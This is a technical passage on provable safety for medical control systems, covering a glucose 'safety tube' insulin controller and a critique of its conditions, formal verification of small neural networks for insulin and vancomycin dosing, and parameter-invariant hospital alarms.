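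The controller works backward from the current glucose level. It calculates how much remote insulin action that level requires, then how much plasma insulin would produce that action, and finally how fast to run the pump. It needs a function $\Psi$ that is 0 for inputs of 0 or less, 1 for inputs of 1 or more, and rises smoothly in between. One suitable choice between 0 and 1 is $\Psi(s)=3s^2-2s^3$, which I use only to show the arithmetic.

 

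1. **Glucose.** The controller rescales glucose to $e_G=(\text{glucose}-125)/55$, which is −1 at 70 mg/dL and 1 at 180. The desired insulin action is $X_{ref}=\kappa_1\Psi(e_G)$, where the gain $\kappa_1$ is the most the controller can ask for. Below 125 mg/dL it asks for none. At 165 mg/dL, $e_G$ is 0.73 and $\Psi$ is 0.82, so a gain of 0.03 per minute gives a desired action of about 0.0245.
2. **Insulin action.** The controller subtracts the estimated insulin action $\hat X$ from the desired one and divides the gap by a permitted error $\rho_X$. The desired plasma insulin, above its resting level, is $I_{ref}=\kappa_2\Psi\big((X_{ref}-\hat X)/\rho_X\big)$. With an estimated action of 0.0225 and a permitted error of 0.004, the gap is half the permitted error and $\Psi$ is 0.5. A gain $\kappa_2$ of 80 mU/L then gives 40 mU/L.
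3. **Plasma insulin.** The pump rate is $u=\bar u\,\Psi\big((I_{ref}-\hat I)/\rho_I\big)$, where $\bar u$ is the pump's limit of 144 mU per minute. If estimated plasma insulin is 38 mU/L and the permitted error is 4, the pump runs at half its limit and delivers 0.36 units in five minutes.

The permitted errors shrink over time, which is why engineers call them funnels:

$$\rho_X(t)=(p_X-q_X)\,e^{-\mu_X t}+q_X$$

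The funnel for insulin action starts at $p_X$, narrows at the rate $\mu_X$ and ends at the smaller value $q_X$. The funnel for plasma insulin has the same form, with $p_I$, $\mu_I$ and $q_I$.

### The six conditions

Each quantity must be able to move away from both of its limits, even in the least favorable patient. This gives two conditions for each of the three stages. A line under a parameter marks the lowest value in its range, and a line above it marks the highest. $\Delta_X$ and $\Delta_I$ are the largest errors in the estimates of insulin action and plasma insulin, and $\bar D$ is the meal ceiling.

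At 180 mg/dL, insulin must remove glucose faster than the largest meal adds it. At 70, the body's own tendency to return to its resting level $G_b$ must outweigh whatever insulin action is left:

$$180\,(\kappa_1-p_X-\Delta_X)>\bar D$$

$$\underline S_G\,(G_b-70)>70\,(p_X+\Delta_X)$$

Insulin action must also keep up with its reference. Let $R_X$ be the fastest change this can require: the top speed of $X_{ref}$, plus $\mu_X(p_X-q_X)$ for the narrowing funnel, plus the fastest growth of the estimation error. Plasma insulin must be able to raise insulin action faster than $R_X$, and natural fading must be able to lower it faster than $R_X$:

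$$\underline P_3(\kappa_2-\Delta_I-p_I)-\overline P_2(\kappa_1+\Delta_X-q_X)>R_X$$

$$\underline P_2(q_X-\Delta_X)-\overline P_3(p_I+\Delta_I)>R_X$$

Finally, the pump at full speed must raise plasma insulin fast enough, and the body must clear it fast enough once the pump stops. $R_I$ is the counterpart of $R_X$ for plasma insulin:

$$\frac{\bar u}{V}-\overline n(\kappa_2-q_I+\Delta_I+I_b)>R_I$$

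$$\underline n(q_I-\Delta_I+I_b)>R_I$$

By the theorem, glucose always stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL and the pump never exceeds its limit, provided that all six conditions hold, the patient starts inside the tube and both funnels, and every parameter, meal and estimation error stays within its limits.

The proof examines what would happen at the first moment a limit was reached. Suppose glucose is approaching 180. The desired insulin action then approaches $\kappa_1$, and the funnel keeps the true action above $\kappa_1-p_X-\Delta_X$. The rate of change of glucose is therefore at most

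$$-180\,(\kappa_1-p_X-\Delta_X)+\bar D<0$$

Glucose is falling at the upper limit, so it cannot cross it. The same reasoning works at the lower limit of 70 and at the edges of both funnels. Singh and colleagues prove the plasma insulin funnel first, then the insulin action funnel, then the glucose limits, because each step relies on the one before. The proof is much shorter than a reachable-set computation because it does not need to calculate a patient's whole trajectory.

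### Results on simulated patients

Singh and colleagues compared five controllers over three simulated days with ten unannounced meals of 25 to 70 grams of carbohydrate. They used two simulated patients, one with average parameters and one with three times the average insulin sensitivity.

| Controller | Average patient: time in range | Average patient: highest glucose (mg/dL) | Sensitive patient: time in range | Sensitive patient: highest glucose (mg/dL) |
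|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glycemic Safety Tube Control | 100% | 170 | 100% | 166 |
| Linear predictive control | 100% | 177 | 100% | 171 |
| Nonlinear predictive control | 96.5% | 198 | 96.7% | 198 |
| PID control with a safety check | 96.9% | 193 | 98.5% | 185 |
| Sliding mode control | 96.3% | 192 | 64.1% | 189 |

The safety tube and linear predictive control both did well, although linear predictive control has no comparable theorem. In the sensitive patient, it kept glucose slightly steadier than the safety tube did. Its main disadvantages were that it repeatedly ran the pump at its limit and needed about 1 millisecond per step instead of 0.002. The extra computation could matter for a small battery, but hardly for a device that doses every five minutes.

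In the 300 further runs that stayed in range, three physiological parameters varied by up to 30 percent, resting values by up to 10 percent and mealtimes by up to an hour. These runs tested the upper limit more than the lower one. In the two-patient comparison, glucose under the safety tube never fell below its resting level of 80 mg/dL, so the controller never had to recover from a value near 70.

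### Can the six conditions hold together?

Singh and colleagues treat the simulations as confirmation of the theorem, but staying in range does not show that the six conditions hold. They give no values for the gains, funnels, meal ceiling or parameter ranges, but the values they do give are enough for a check.

The upward conditions leave a wide margin. At full speed the pump adds 144/12 = 12 mU/L of plasma insulin per minute, which can sustain at most about 130 mU/L with average clearance. At the average insulin sensitivity of 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, that level supports an insulin action of 0.067 per minute. This is enough at 180 mg/dL to offset a meal adding 12 mg/dL per minute, four times the 3 mg/dL per minute that Patient A's meal added.

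The downward conditions are much tighter. With the resting glucose of 80 used in the simulations and average glucose effectiveness, the condition at 70 mg/dL becomes

$$p_X+\Delta_X<\frac{0.028\times 10}{70}=0.004$$

Because $q_X$ is smaller than $p_X$, the left side of the condition on fading insulin action is below $0.025\times 0.004=0.0001$. The right side is at least the maximum rate of change of the desired insulin action, which depends on how fast glucose changes.

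Consider a patient just below 180 mg/dL who is not eating. Glucose effectiveness alone brings glucose down to 125 in

$$\frac{\ln(100/45)}{0.028}\approx 28.5\ \text{minutes}$$

and insulin makes the fall faster. During that time the desired insulin action drops from nearly $\kappa_1$ to zero, so its top speed is at least $\kappa_1/28.5$. The fading condition then requires $0.025\,q_X>\kappa_1/28.5$, or $q_X>1.4\,\kappa_1$. But the condition at 180 mg/dL requires $\kappa_1$ to be larger than $p_X$, which is larger than $q_X$. No choice of gains and funnels satisfies both, however small the meals are.

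The physical reason is that insulin action takes about 28 minutes to halve, while the controller requires it to disappear in roughly the same time.

A higher resting glucose of 110 mg/dL helps, but not enough to cover patient A's meal. The limit on leftover insulin action rises to 0.016 per minute, and the left side of the fading condition rises to 0.0004. The fall from 180 to 125 mg/dL now takes 55 minutes, so $\kappa_1$ must be below $1.375\,q_X$. The condition at 180 mg/dL then limits the meal ceiling to at most $180\times 0.375\times 0.016\approx 1.1$ mg/dL per minute, about a third of patient A's meal.

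The theorem may therefore be correct but not apply to the average patient in the simulations. The controller could still be safe, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They are also stricter than safety requires. They limit errors in insulin action to 0.004 at all times, but an error that small is dangerous only near 70 mg/dL. Conditions that allowed larger errors at higher glucose might be satisfiable, but they would need a new proof.

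### Estimates treated as hard bounds

No sensor in daily use measures insulin action or plasma insulin. Singh and colleagues estimate both with an extended Kalman filter, which predicts the patient's next state from a model and corrects that prediction with each CGM reading. They call the controller model-free because its own formulas use only the resting glucose, but the filter uses the average Bergman parameters.

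The filter also calculates a standard deviation for each estimate, and the proof assumes the error never exceeds three standard deviations. Even if the errors follow a bell curve and the filter's settings are right, the error will exceed that bound 0.27 percent of the time, or about four minutes a day, so the proof does not guarantee safety at all times.

A larger problem is that the filter has no term for food. When patient A eats and glucose rises, the filter can account for the rise only by lowering its estimate of insulin action. If it gave the readings full weight, it would estimate A's insulin action at −0.01 instead of 0.01, the same error as when A forgets to report a meal. That error of 0.02 exceeds 0.016, the most that the funnel and the estimation error can total for A under the condition at 70 mg/dL. The calculated standard deviation would not reveal this error, because it is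 based on the model and the designer's noise settings, not on the filter's actual errors.

Paoletti and colleagues compared this type of filter with an estimator that infers the meals and exercise most consistent with recent readings. Glucose was in range about 44 percent of the time with the filter and more than 94 percent with the other estimator. They used a different model and controller, so the safety tube may not perform as badly, but unannounced meals are clearly a weak point of such filters. Conformal prediction cannot easily supply a better bound, because it requires the true insulin action of past patients.

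The proof assumes that the controller receives true glucose values. Singh and colleagues define a bound on glucose error, but none of the six conditions includes it. With a 15-minute sensor lag, the controller would keep calling for insulin action after patient B's true glucose had fallen below 125 mg/dL, although its rule calls for none below that level.

### Insulin that waits under the skin

In the proof's model, insulin enters the blood at once, without first forming a deposit under the skin. Townsend, Seron and Goodwin (2017), in *Characterisation of Optimal Responses to Pulse Inputs in the Bergman Minimal Model*, include this stage. Plasma insulin then follows

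$$\dot I_p=\frac{I_{sc}-I_p}{\tau_2}$$

where $I_{sc}$ is the insulin concentration under the skin and $\tau_2$ is a time constant. After the pump stops, plasma insulin keeps rising for as long as $I_{sc}$ is higher than $I_p$. The last of the six conditions assumes the opposite, that plasma insulin starts to fall as soon as the pump stops. The controller does not track the deposit, so it can go on adding insulin when enough is already on its way.

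Singh and colleagues leave this delay and the sensor's lag to future work, but their tests on the 13-variable simulator give some idea of the effect. Without meals, three of the six virtual patients went above 180 mg/dL at some point, though none had low glucose. With three meals, each patient's time in range was between 89.6 and 98.8 percent.

Delay also limits what any controller can achieve. Suppose insulin has no noticeable effect for its first 30 minutes, and someone with a resting glucose of 110 starts an unannounced meal that adds $D$ mg/dL per minute. After half an hour glucose has risen by

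$$\frac{D}{0.028}\left(1-e^{-0.028\times 30}\right)\approx 20.3\,D$$

If $D$ is more than about 3.4, glucose passes 180 before the first extra insulin can act. No controller can then guarantee that glucose stays in range unless it gives insulin before it has any information about the meal, which is dangerous if the meal never comes.

Announcing the meal helps but does not remove the conflict. Townsend and colleagues prove that, for a single insulin dose at a given time, keeping glucose above a chosen minimum makes some peak unavoidable, and that raising the minimum raises this unavoidable peak. Townsend, Seron and Magdelaine (2022), in *Optimal Responses to Constrained Bolus Inputs to Models of T1D*, extend the analysis to another diabetes model and show that once a dose produces the lowest possible peak, any attempt to lower it further causes hypoglycemia. These results assume that the designer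 knows the patient and the meal exactly. *Control Limitations in Models of T1DM* reports that the best dose is generally not robust to errors in that knowledge, though more cautious doses can avoid hypoglycemia and still produce a lower peak than standard treatment.

### Choosing the ranges

Wider ranges cover more patients but make the conditions harder to meet. If the range includes a patient whose insulin action builds up 30 percent more slowly than average and fades 30 percent faster, the largest meal the pump can offset drops from 12 to 6.5 mg/dL per minute. At the lower limit, a patient with a resting glucose of 72 and glucose effectiveness 30 percent below average can tolerate leftover insulin action of only 0.00056 per minute, a seventh of what the average patient can tolerate. Both patients lie within the variation that Singh and colleagues simulated. If the range includes anyone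 whose resting glucose is 70 or lower, no controller of this type can meet the conditions.

Controllers without such strict conditions involve a similar trade-off. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* tested a single robust controller on a group of simulated adults. Time in range was satisfactory, but the controller had difficulty preventing hypoglycemia.

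Developers have to estimate the ranges from patients. Suppose a developer measures four parameters in 15 people and uses the lowest and highest value of each as the limits. If a new patient is exchangeable with these 15, the chance that the new patient has the lowest or highest value of a given parameter among all 16 is 2 in 16. Over four parameters, the chance of falling outside at least one range could be as high as 50 percent. Guaranteeing that this chance is at most 5 percent takes 159 patients. A theorem that holds "for every patient in the ranges" therefore gives a probabilistic guarantee for the next patient, and the probability depends on how many patients were used to set the ranges.

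Even 159 patients may be too few, because developers cannot measure these parameters directly and must estimate them from glucose and meal records. Overstating a meal by 40 percent made patient A's insulin action look 80 percent too high. The ranges must also cover changes in each person over time, such as those caused by illness, puberty or exercise the day before. Data from more patients or circumstances can widen the observed extremes but never narrow them, so collecting more data makes the ranges more trustworthy but also makes it less likely that any controller can work across them.

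## Proving properties of a trained network

The safety tube's proof was short because only three formulas determine the pump rate. A neural network computes its output from thousands or more fitted numbers, and nobody can work out their combined effect by hand. A network verifier is a program that automates this reasoning. The user specifies a set of inputs and a limit on the output. The verifier then proves that the output stays within the limit for every input in the set, finds a counterexample (an input in the set whose output breaks the limit), or runs out of time without an answer.

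### Bounding a two-neuron network

Consider a toy network that turns a glucose reading $g$ into a correction dose of insulin. Like most networks that verifiers handle well, it uses neurons that output zero unless their input is positive. It has two of them:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;g-100),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;g-140)$$

$$\text{dose}=0.02\,h_1-0.01\,h_2$$

Suppose the dose must never exceed 1.5 units for any reading from 70 to 180 mg/dL. The simplest method, interval propagation, pushes the whole range through the network one layer at a time:

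1. $g-100$ lies between −30 and 80, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 80.
2. $g-140$ lies between −70 and 40, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 40.
3. The dose is highest if $h_1=80$ and $h_2=0$, which gives 1.6 units.

This upper bound is correct but too high to prove the limit of 1.5. It combines $h_1=80$ with $h_2=0$, which cannot occur together, because $h_1$ is 80 only at a reading of 180, where $h_2$ is 40. A verifier can rule out this combination by splitting the problem at 140, where the second neuron switches on. Below 140, $h_2$ is zero and the dose is at most $0.02\times 40=0.8$ units. Above 140, both neurons are on and the network is a straight line, $\text{dose}=0.01g-0.6$, which reaches 1.2 units at 180. The limit of 1.5 therefore holds for every reading in the range. If the limit were 1 unit, the verifier would return a counterexample, such as a reading of 180.

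Every additional neuron can double the number of on-off patterns. A network with 192 hidden neurons has up to $2^{192}$ patterns (about $6\times 10^{57}$), so verifiers use bounds to rule out most of them without examining them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines a refined form of bound propagation with splitting. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

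Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof is harder to check. Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, whereas a processor rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues note that a result extremely close to a limit can change depending on the software that runs the network. A developer can allow for this by proving that the network meets a slightly stricter limit than the device needs.

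The proof for the toy network covers a reading of 163.7 mg/dL even if no patient has ever had one, which is the main attraction of verification when data are scarce. A trial needs thousands of unharmed patients to show that harm is very rare. Proving a limit on a network's output requires no patients, and the limit holds even for rare combinations of inputs that a trial would probably miss. But the limit protects a patient only if outputs within it are safe for that patient, and showing that requires a model of the body.

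### Vancomycin dosing over unlimited time

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe bacterial infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may fail to stop the infection. Hospitals usually measure its level in a patient's blood only occasionally, so they have few data on how any one patient handles the drug. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to choose a dose every 12 hours and proves that, in a simple model of the body, the blood level never exceeds a toxic limit.

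The model treats the body as a single container. A dose $D$ taken by mouth produces this concentration after time $t$:

$$C(D,t)=\frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t}-e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

Here $k_a$ is the rate at which the drug enters the blood, $k_e$ the rate at which the body eliminates it, and $V_d$ the volume in which it spreads. The concentration rises, peaks at time $\ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a-k_e)$ and then falls. Because the model's equations are linear, the concentration after several doses is exactly the sum of the contributions from each dose. Sirman and colleagues call this sum an overestimate, but it provides no safety margin.

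*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same case study, uses $k_a=4.5$, $k_e=3.5$, $V_d=10$ and a toxic limit of 30 in one check. With these values, a dose $D$ raises the concentration by at most $0.0415\,D$, and this peak comes after 0.25 time units. The values illustrate the method rather than a realistic treatment. If the time unit is an hour, the drug's half-life is 12 minutes. If it is a day, the half-life is a plausible 4.8 hours, but the dosing interval of 2 means one dose every two days.

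All the training data came from a simulation. A rule-based controller treated 50 virtual patients for 24 days, and each decision became a training example consisting of the drug concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age, weight and chosen dose. This produced about 2,400 examples to train a network with roughly 9,000 adjustable numbers. Such a network could easily behave strangely on inputs between the examples, so checking all possible inputs is more useful than testing a few hundred simulated cases.

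### From one dose to all future doses

The property to verify concerns a single decision. If the current concentration is $c$ and the network $N$ chooses the dose, then

$$c+0.0415\,N(c,\text{temperature},\text{white cells},\text{age},\text{weight})\le 30$$

At a concentration of 20, for example, the network may raise the level by at most 10, which allows a dose of up to 241. The property must hold for every concentration from 0 to 30, temperature from 36.5 to 40 °C, white cell count from 7.5 to 20 thousand per microliter, age from 18 to 89 and weight from 50 to 100 kg. Because the expression is linear in the network's output, the verifier Marabou can check it.

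The step from one decision to all future ones is a proof by induction:

1. When a dose is due, the concentration $c$ is at most 30.
2. The previous dose has already passed its peak, because the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to peak. All earlier contributions are therefore falling and will never again total more than $c$.
3. The new dose adds at most its own peak, so by the verified property the total stays at or below 30.
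4. The concentration is therefore at most 30 when the next dose is due, and the argument starts again.

These steps do not depend on how many doses came before, so the result holds for unlimited time. Tools that compute reachable sets for a network and a patient together usually cannot prove a result for unlimited time, because their enclosures grow with every time step. Daggitt and colleagues report that these tools are usually limited to a few hundred time steps.

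Marabou confirmed the property for the trained network. Sirman and colleagues wrote the induction in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof by software. The Rocq proof runs to about 1,200 lines and holds for any positive values of $k_a$, $k_e$ and $V_d$, as long as the rates $k_a$ and $k_e$ differ. Each Marabou check covers only one set of values, so a patient with different values needs a new check.

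The two parts do not yet form a single machine-checked proof, because Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom. A bug in Marabou or in the translation between the tools could therefore invalidate the result. Marabou also does not handle strict inequalities well, so Sirman and colleagues had it check separately that the network's dose is below 0.001, which they count as zero, when the concentration is within 1 percent of the limit. A real pump would have to round such doses down to zero for the proof to apply.

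The theorem has another gap for patients who already have vancomycin in their blood, because its formula for the total concentration counts only the doses that the network has chosen. Suppose a patient starts at 25, with more realistic rates of $k_a=1$ and $k_e=0.1$ per hour, and the network gives almost nothing at first. Twelve hours later, 30 percent of the original drug remains, but the formula gives a concentration close to zero. The network may then choose a dose that adds 30, which takes the true level to about 36. A simple fix is to give the network the full concentration, including the earlier drug. The same induction then works, provided that the earlier drug is past its peak.

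The proof also does not establish whether the treatment works. A network that always gave a dose of 0.0005 would satisfy every verified property and leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues wanted to show that a network can meet the specification, not to find the best doses, so they did not evaluate their network as a treatment.

They expect the method to extend to any drug taken by mouth and to many other systems in which the effect of each action has a single peak. Insulin pumps don't fit this pattern because they deliver a dose every five minutes. The effects of earlier doses are still rising when the next one is due, so step 2 fails. A proof for a pump would have to account for delivered insulin that has yet to act.

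### Testing whether more insulin lowers predicted glucose

Researchers can also verify a glucose predictor instead of a dosing policy. Because food and insulin usually appear together in patients' records, a predictor can wrongly learn that insulin raises glucose. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, looked for this mistake in small networks trained on data from a clinical trial of people aged 11 to 57. The networks received 30 minutes of glucose and insulin data and predicted glucose an hour later. Kushner and colleagues removed sequences with a recorded meal between the inputs and the predicted reading, so that food would not affect the comparison.

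The check compares two copies of the same network that receive identical inputs, except that the second gets up to 0.1 units more insulin at one chosen time. A solver searches for the inputs that make the second copy's prediction exceed the first's by the most. If the largest difference is zero or negative, extra insulin at that time never raises predicted glucose. The search covered glucose readings from 40 to 400 mg/dL that changed by at most 25 between readings, and doses up to 5 units.

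An ordinary network failed the check, as did one with separate first-layer neurons for glucose and insulin. At worst, an extra 0.1 units of insulin raised predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL. The first counterexample was unconvincing because its glucose values jumped up and down in a way rarely seen in patients, so Kushner and colleagues repeated the search on 10,800 glucose traces from the trial, varying only the insulin. They found violations of nearly the same size. In one trace, where glucose had fallen to 43 mg/dL, increasing a dose given 15 minutes earlier from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the prediction from 181 to 208 mg/dL.

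The network's violations were largest when glucose was normal or low, which is when a wrong dose is most dangerous, and smallest when it was high. Only 6 percent of the training readings were below 70 mg/dL. Kushner and colleagues suggest that the data more often show glucose falling after insulin when readings are high, because people then take correction doses without a meal.

### Building the correct sign into the network

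A designer can prevent the error by restricting the signs of the network's weights, the numbers that multiply each input. Kushner and colleagues started from the network with separate glucose and insulin neurons. They allowed only zero or negative weights from the insulin inputs to the first layer, and only zero or positive weights after that. More insulin then never raises the outputs of the first insulin neurons. Later layers can't reverse this effect, since a neuron's output never falls when its input rises. During training, the program sets any weight with the wrong sign to zero.

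| Predictor | Root-mean-square error (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% of the true value | Can extra insulin raise the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 46 | 63% | yes |
| Separate glucose and insulin neurons | 47 | 62% | yes |
| Separate neurons, restricted signs | 46 | 61% | no |
| Assume that glucose stays the same | 56 | 58% | no |

The restriction reduced accuracy by almost nothing in this comparison, but all the networks predicted poorly. Namazi and Shakeri's forecaster made much smaller errors an hour ahead, although it was tested on different patients. A better predictor might lose more accuracy under the restriction, as Emerson and colleagues' comparison suggests, but a small loss is a reasonable trade-off in a controller.

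The last row of the table shows how weak the property is. A rule that ignores insulin also passes, because its prediction never rises when insulin is added. The size of insulin's effect matters as much as its direction. Suppose one unit lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, but the network predicts a fall of only 5. The network passes the check, yet a controller that used it to lower glucose by 50 would request ten units instead of one. A useful specification would also require a minimum and a maximum effect per unit, and those limits have to come from physiology or patient data.

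*Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) later applied the idea to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from similar past cases. It warns that such a model can also fit the data while getting the effects of insulin and food wrong, and adds physiological constraints to prevent this. An early safety case for an insulin system, *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), used a network with only eight neurons in each of two layers because larger networks are harder to verify.

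*A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) splits the predictor into ten small networks, each representing one part of a physiological model, such as insulin under the skin or glucose in the blood. The two-copy check can then test whether each network's output changes in the direction given by the corresponding equation. This covers more of the physiology than a single test of insulin against glucose. But the check tolerates violations too small to matter physiologically, and small errors in several networks could add up over a long simulation.

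To represent individuals, a further network is trained for each person on two weeks of their data, with heart rate and sleep among its inputs. Across 394 people, simulated time in range averaged 75.1 percent, compared with 74.4 percent in the real data. The check covers the ten shared networks but not the personal one. Because the personal network also receives estimates of insulin's effect, it could in principle reverse the direction of that effect, even though the shared networks get it right.

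### A correct network with a wrong patient model

The safety guarantee in the vancomycin proof depends heavily on the patient model around the verified network. With no drug in the blood, the verified property allows a dose of up to 723, which brings the assumed patient's peak drug concentration exactly to the limit of 30. The same dose has very different effects if one of the model's assumptions is wrong.

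| True patient | Peak concentration after a dose of 723 |
|---|---|
| as the model assumes | 30 |
| eliminates the drug half as fast | 40 |
| has half the assumed distribution volume | 60 |
| receives the drug directly into the blood | 72 |

All of these cases are plausible. Vancomycin can damage the kidneys, which clear it from the body, so elimination may slow during treatment. The simulation that produced the training data adjusted the distribution volume for age and weight, but Sirman and colleagues used a fixed volume in the verified property to keep it linear. Using the smallest plausible volume would also keep it linear, but patients with larger volumes would get lower doses. For severe infections outside the gut, hospitals give vancomycin into a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it. The model's slow absorption by mouth does not describe this treatment, although the peak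 would be somewhat below 72 because an infusion takes an hour or more.

The input ranges also exclude some patients. A white cell count of 6 thousand per microliter is normal, but the verified range starts at 7.5 thousand. In sepsis, body temperature and white cell count can both fall below normal, so some of the sickest patients are also excluded. The network still produces a dose for excluded patients, but the proof does not cover it. A device would need to check its inputs against the verified ranges and use another treatment rule when any input is outside them.

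A faulty measurement can make a dose unsafe despite the proof, even when the patient matches the model. Suppose the true concentration is 25 but the laboratory reports 10. The verified property then allows a dose that adds up to 20, and the true concentration rises to about 33. If the designer knows the largest possible error, the specification can include it. Daggitt and colleagues do this for a car that must stay on the road when its position sensor may be off by up to 0.25 units. For vancomycin, if a result could be up to 5 too low, the verifier would have to prove that the reported concentration, plus 5, plus the new dose's peak never exceeds 30, and that the network gives no dose when the reported concentration is above 25. This lowers the largest permitted dose by a sixth when the reported concentration is zero. The proof would still assume that the error never exceeds 5, which no analysis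 of the network can establish.

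## Alarms whose false alarm rate does not depend on the patient

The vancomycin proof failed for patients whose elimination rate or distribution volume differed from the assumed values. A monitor can perform some safety checks without such values. Similarly, a driver can check a car's brakes by pressing the pedal and seeing whether the car slows down, without knowing the friction of the brake pads. *Parameter-Invariant Monitor Design for Cyber Physical Systems* (Weimer, Ivanov and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to explain parameter-invariant monitors, which are alarms designed so that a patient's unknown physiology does not affect whether they sound. Statisticians call such unknowns nuisance parameters because they affect the measurements but not the answer to the question being tested.

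Most hospital alarms compare one signal with a fixed limit. *Parameter-Invariant Design of Medical Alarms* (Weimer, Ivanov and colleagues, 2015) cites studies in which 57 to 99 percent of these alarms were false, so staff stopped trusting them. Parameter-invariant monitors aim for a constant false alarm rate, meaning the probability of an alarm when nothing has happened is the same for every patient. The mathematics comes from radar, where the background noise also varies from place to place.

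### Removing the level and the scale

Suppose a monitor takes three readings and should raise an alarm if the last one jumps. One patient's readings are 100, 100 and 106, and another's are 180, 180 and 192. The patients differ in their usual level and in how noisy their readings are, and the designer knows neither.

1. Subtract each patient's mean, which is 102 for the first and 184 for the second. This leaves −2, −2, 4 and −4, −4, 8.
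2. Divide by the length of each list, the square root of the sum of its squares. The lengths are 4.9 and 9.8, and both lists become −0.41, −0.41, 0.82.

Any test that uses only this pattern gives the same result for both patients. After the first step, the three numbers always add up to zero, so they describe a point on a plane. The second step keeps only the point's direction. If the noise is independent, Gaussian (bell-shaped) and equally strong in all three readings, every direction is equally likely when nothing has happened. The designer can set the alarm to sound whenever the direction is within 9 degrees of a pure jump, on either side. The false alarm rate is then 18/360, or 5 percent, whatever the patient's level or the noise strength. Both patients' readings point exactly in the direction of a jump and trigger the alarm, while the readings 100, 103, 106 are 30 degrees away and don't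 trigger it.

With a fixed limit, the false alarm rate depends on how noisy the patient's readings are. If the alarm sounds whenever the last reading is more than 8 above the average of the first two, the false alarm rate is 5 percent when the noise has a standard deviation of 4 and 21 percent when the standard deviation is 8.

The invariant test cannot distinguish a trivial jump from a dangerous one when the readings have the same pattern, as 100, 100, 101 and 100, 100, 200 do. It also misses more jumps than a test designed with knowledge of the patient's level and noise. For a jump of three standard deviations, that test could detect 91 percent of cases, compared with about 30 percent for the three-reading invariant test at the same false alarm rate. With 30 readings, the invariant test would detect about 89 percent, because the other 29 give a fairly good estimate of the patient's level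 and noise. These readings all come from the patient being monitored, so the test needs no training data from anyone else.

### The general test

Weimer and colleagues write the readings in a time window as a list $y$:

$$y=F\mu+\theta_0G_0\rho_0+\theta_1G_1\rho_1+\sigma n$$

The columns of $F$, $G_0$ and $G_1$ are known signal shapes. Those in $F$ can appear whether or not the event has happened, in unknown amounts $\mu$. Those in $G_0$ appear only if it has happened, and those in $G_1$ only if it has not. The numbers $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ give the strength of these signals, while $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$, which have length 1, give the mix of shapes. The noise $n$ has an unknown scale $\sigma$. The two hypotheses are

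$$H_0\ \text{(no event)}:\ \theta_0=0,\ \theta_1>0\qquad\qquad H_1\ \text{(event)}:\ \theta_0>0,\ \theta_1=0$$

These are the labels in the paper's case studies. Its general section swaps them.

A designer can always rewrite the shapes so that all columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. A projection then removes everything that $F$ and $G_1$ could explain, whatever the amounts:

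$$z=(I-FF^\top-G_1G_1^\top)\,y$$

In the example with three readings, $F$ is a column of equal numbers, there is no $G_1$, and the projection subtracts the mean. The evidence for an event is the part of the remainder that the event shapes explain:

$$t_0=\frac{\lVert G_0^\top z\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

If there was no event, both the numerator and the denominator are proportional to $\sigma$, so the noise scale cancels. Swapping $G_0$ and $G_1$ gives a second statistic, $t_1$, which measures the evidence against an event. A test that always returned zero would also be invariant, but it would never detect an event, so designers try to remove only what the nuisance parameters could have produced.

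The monitor compares each statistic with its own threshold, $\eta_0$ or $\eta_1$:

| $t_0$, evidence for an event | $t_1$, evidence against an event | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| at or above $\eta_0$ | below $\eta_1$ | alarm |
| below $\eta_0$ | at or above $\eta_1$ | no alarm |
| below $\eta_0$ | below $\eta_1$ | warning: low power |
| at or above $\eta_0$ | at or above $\eta_1$ | warning: inaccurate model |

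A low-power warning means the data are too noisy to decide between the hypotheses at the chosen error rates. An inaccurate-model warning means the readings fit neither hypothesis, perhaps because the patient has a different problem. An ordinary alarm must output yes or no in both situations.

With Gaussian noise, the designer can set $\eta_0$ to keep the probability of a false alarm within a chosen limit, and $\eta_1$ to keep the probability of wrongly deciding "no alarm" during an event within another. The second limit does not guarantee that the monitor detects events, because a monitor that issued a low-power warning during every event would satisfy it without ever raising an alarm.

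The clearest check of invariance comes from a building, where the experimenters could change the unknown parameter themselves. Weimer and colleagues describe a test at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden, in which a monitor looked for a stuck air vent while a window was open, closed or changing. They set the monitor to miss 10 percent of faults, and it missed between 9.8 and 10.1 percent in all three conditions. A detector designed for an open window missed 18 percent when the window was closed, and one designed for a closed window missed 15 percent when it was open. The invariant monitor's false alarm rate, which the designers had not chosen to fix, varied from 0.2 to 5.1 percent.

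### Meals in 61 patients

*Physiology-Invariant Meal Detection for Type 1 Diabetes* (Weimer, Chen and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to unannounced meals. It uses a linear version of the Bergman model with added stages for insulin under the skin and food in the gut. In this model, each glucose reading is a weighted sum of the previous five readings and recent insulin doses, plus the effect of any food and noise. The weights depend on insulin sensitivity, absorption speed and other physiology, so they differ between patients A and B, whose insulin acts with different strength. The projection removes whatever any set of weights could explain, which should leave only the effect of food and noise.

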